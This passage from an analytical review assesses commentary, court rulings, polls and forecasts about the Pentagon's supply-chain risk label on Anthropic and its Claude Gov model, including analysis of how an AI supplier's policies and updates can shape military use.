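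A more cautious conservative view appeared after the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* argued that the judges were right to be careful with military judgments. It also noted the Justice Department's technical objection that the statute sending these cases to the D.C. Circuit does not expressly let it suspend an exclusion while it considers the case. A reader could accept both points and still think the label unlawful.

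### Dependence on a private supplier

Wei and Shu, whose design for replaceable models came out in March, declined to take a side on the label. They described five ways a supplier can shape military decisions without any ill intent. The first three are familiar from the Anthropic dispute. A supplier can build its policies into the model or the contract, change the model's behavior in an update, or gain bargaining power because the customer knows the supplier might withdraw.

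The other two are easier to miss. A customer may be unable to find out why a model refused or changed an answer, because only the supplier understands the model well enough. The department's staff may also get so used to what a model will and won't do that they follow the supplier's policy without noticing.

The evidence on Claude Gov supports some of these worries more than others. Anthropic did build restrictions into the model and the contract. The Pentagon could refuse updates, which removes much of the danger from them. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully explain Claude's refusals, and Anthropic may not be able to either. The Pentagon did depend on Claude, which could have given Anthropic bargaining power, but Amodei offered to help with a move to another supplier. There is no evidence on whether analysts had begun to adopt Anthropic's habits.

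This account gives the Pentagon good reason to worry but does little to support its remedy. All five dangers would remain if the Pentagon replaced Claude with a competitor's model and changed nothing else. A competitor that accepts "all lawful uses" gives up some contractual control, but it still trains the model, writes the updates and can leave the market.

Wei and Shu relied on press reports about the dispute and wrote before the courts had established who could access the installed model. Their paper is useful as a list of things to check, but it cannot show how serious any of them was in Anthropic's case.

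The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* looked beyond the two parties to public distrust of AI, citing a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 60 percent of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully. On this view, neither a company's promises nor the Pentagon's would have reassured many people. This distrust helps explain why the dispute became so public, but it doesn't bear on whether Claude was a security risk.

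### Who examined the technical evidence

Most of these analysts argued from law or principle. None reported testing Claude Gov, and most of the evidence about Anthropic's access to it came from the company's and the Pentagon's own witnesses.

| Who | View of the label | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endrias and Rozenshtein | Unlawful | Statutes, public statements | Rozenshtein later filed a brief for Anthropic |
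| Foundation for American Innovation | Unlawful on the record | Required procedures | Wants the power kept for proper use |
| 149 former judges | Unlawful | Principles of judicial review | Authority of the courts |
| TechNet and other trade groups | Unlawful and costly | Procurement law, members' experience | Members sell to the government; some back or compete with Anthropic |
| Thayer | Justified | Democratic accountability | Institute aligned with the president |
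| Wei and Shu | No verdict | Theory, press reports | Promote a design related to Shu's institute |

Two law firms that advise contractors came closest to addressing the technical question of whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. In April one of them, Jones Walker, noted that the D.C. Circuit had ordered both sides to address that question, and that Judge Lin had already treated the lack of access after delivery as decisive. Much of the case came to depend on that lack of access, although the two courts gave it different weight.

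In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that after the government dropped its claim about deployed models, the court's majority relied on Anthropic's training of Claude and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The firm analyzed the judicial opinion and did not inspect the software, but it separated the refuted claim from the surviving one, which many commentators did not do.

### What the polls asked

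Three polls asked Americans about the dispute between February 25 and mid-March, before either court had ruled:

| Poll | Respondents | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | Those aware of the dispute, among 1,976 adults | Is penalizing the company overreach or necessary? | 50% overreach, 35% necessary |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | Whose position is closer to yours, Anthropic's or Hegseth's? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% unsure |
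| Data for Progress, released March 11 | Voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published the February poll it commissioned as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Some 67 percent of respondents said companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even when the government disagrees, and 53 percent said companies should have a right to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

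Morning Consult conducted that poll two days before Hegseth announced the label, and 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. If "aware" means the other 44 percent, about 870 people were asked about overreach, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The overall 15-point lead is well outside that margin. Republicans called the penalty necessary by 44 to 39 percent, which is probably too close to call in such a small group. According to ITIF, 30 percent of all respondents were unsure about risk designations themselves.

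Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) gives the clearest account of how a poll presented the dispute. The online survey described Anthropic as limiting military uses "to prevent misuse", and Hegseth as saying that AI companies have a duty to support national defense "without conditions". Hegseth actually demanded all *lawful* uses, so the law would still have been a condition. The wording probably favored Anthropic.

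The same voters had answered a more general question about a company that objects to some military uses of its software. Only 17 percent said the military should be able to use the technology anyway, while 42 percent said the company should decide and 23 percent wanted a compromise. On the named dispute, 31 percent sided with Hegseth, which suggests that many people were answering as supporters or opponents of the administration, though that question also left out the compromise. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78 to 4 and Republicans with Hegseth by 62 to 14. Change Research's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines" is therefore wrong, although independents backed the company by 60 to 17 and people from military families by 44 to 35.

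Some Trump voters told Change Research that a company that takes $200 million from the government cannot decide afterward how the government uses the product. The reaction is natural, but the two prohibitions were already in the contract when the Pentagon signed it.

The advocacy group Demand Progress, which released the Data for Progress poll, said that significant majorities opposed the government's plans to use AI for military and surveillance purposes. The questions covered only whether the government should be able to force companies to provide access. Sixty-six percent of respondents, including 52 percent of Republicans, said it should not be able to do so to analyze Americans' personal data. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic but then excluded it instead, so these answers concern a measure the government never took.

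Public opinion is relevant to whether the Pentagon should accept limits on surveillance, but it can't establish whether Anthropic was able or likely to sabotage Claude. The published questions did not cover that.

### Responses to the appeals ruling

The September ruling shifted the debate from Anthropic to every other contractor. On the day of the decision, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) quoted Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), as saying the ruling "should alarm any government contractor". The association had joined the TechNet brief, so it was criticizing a ruling against the side it had supported.

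A week later CCIA published a fuller analysis by the litigator Burke Kappler, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Kappler set out the two definitions the majority relied on. To "manipulate" is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is to "decline to grant or allow". Together, they cover any supplier that arranges its product to decline to do something. Kappler concluded that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool for federal buyers.

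The criticism of the definitions is strong, because there is something almost every product will not do. Kappler went further and argued that the ruling undermines ordinary, openly stated license terms. That goes beyond what the majority held, since the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Judge Henderson's dissent shows why a contractor might worry anyway. She described the majority's test as covering a company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" on how its product functions, and most software companies are technically able to do that.

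Frazier, writing in Lawfare on October 15, defended the use of hearings, committee reports and floor statements to work out what Congress meant. Some judges distrust such evidence because legislators can say anything in a speech. Frazier conceded that it doesn't settle a case but argued that justices with different approaches to interpretation still consult it. This is a useful reply to the majority's reliance on a dictionary, although the legislative history about Huawei and Kaspersky shows what prompted the law more clearly than how far Congress meant it to reach.

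On October 20 Panetta, former national security officials and the Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. They claimed that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). Neither claim helps a judge decide what "manipulate" means. The first might matter to a defense secretary choosing between policies, since a label that discourages capable suppliers itself harms security.

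### Forecasts and results

Endrias and Rozenshtein made the boldest forecast on March 2, when they called the government's legal position "close to untenable" and the designation "a show of force that will not stick". They were right about every measure except the Section 4713 designation, which was still in force in late November.

They misread the procedure. They thought Hegseth was using Section 3252 because his announcement was immediate and unilateral, whereas FASCSA, they said, required an interagency council and 30 days' notice. Those requirements describe the council's exclusion orders, not Section 4713, which Hegseth used the next day. Their analysis of the measures they considered was correct, but they wrongly expected the courts to stop the label altogether.

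They also raised the cynical possibility that the administration expected to lose and wanted credit for trying. Later events count against that, since the government defended the label for months, won on one statute, and replaced Claude.

Reporters at the May 19 hearing reached opposite conclusions. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reported that the panel appeared likely to rule against the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government reported that the panel seemed skeptical of Anthropic, because two of the three judges had pressed the company's lawyer hard. Bloomberg was right. Judge Henderson's attack on the Pentagon was the most memorable part of the hearing, but she had only one of the three votes.

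National Review was right that the April order had not decided the case. But the order was an early sign of how much weight the panel would give to military judgment, and two of the three judges who signed it went on to uphold the label.

The investors' forecasts are harder to assess. Russell, a fund manager, told Fortune that he did not expect "any real negative impact" from the Pentagon's move because it was "really just one contract". Anthropic's record share listing in November supports his forecast, but only for the designation that survived. Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures within three weeks, so nobody can know how they would have affected the company. For the same reason, nobody can test Anthropic's own forecast of billions in lost revenue.

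The trade associations predicted that companies would reconsider working for the government. There is little evidence of that so far, and OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement on the day of Hegseth's announcement. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, raised the possibility that contractors will become more careful about publicizing their disputes with the Pentagon. If they also become less open about the limits built into their products, the Pentagon will know less about what it is buying.

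In the latest forecast, Morse predicted that the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case. That prediction was still untested in late November. Morse based it on only three earlier reversals, which would be more informative alongside a count of the similar rulings that the full court let stand.
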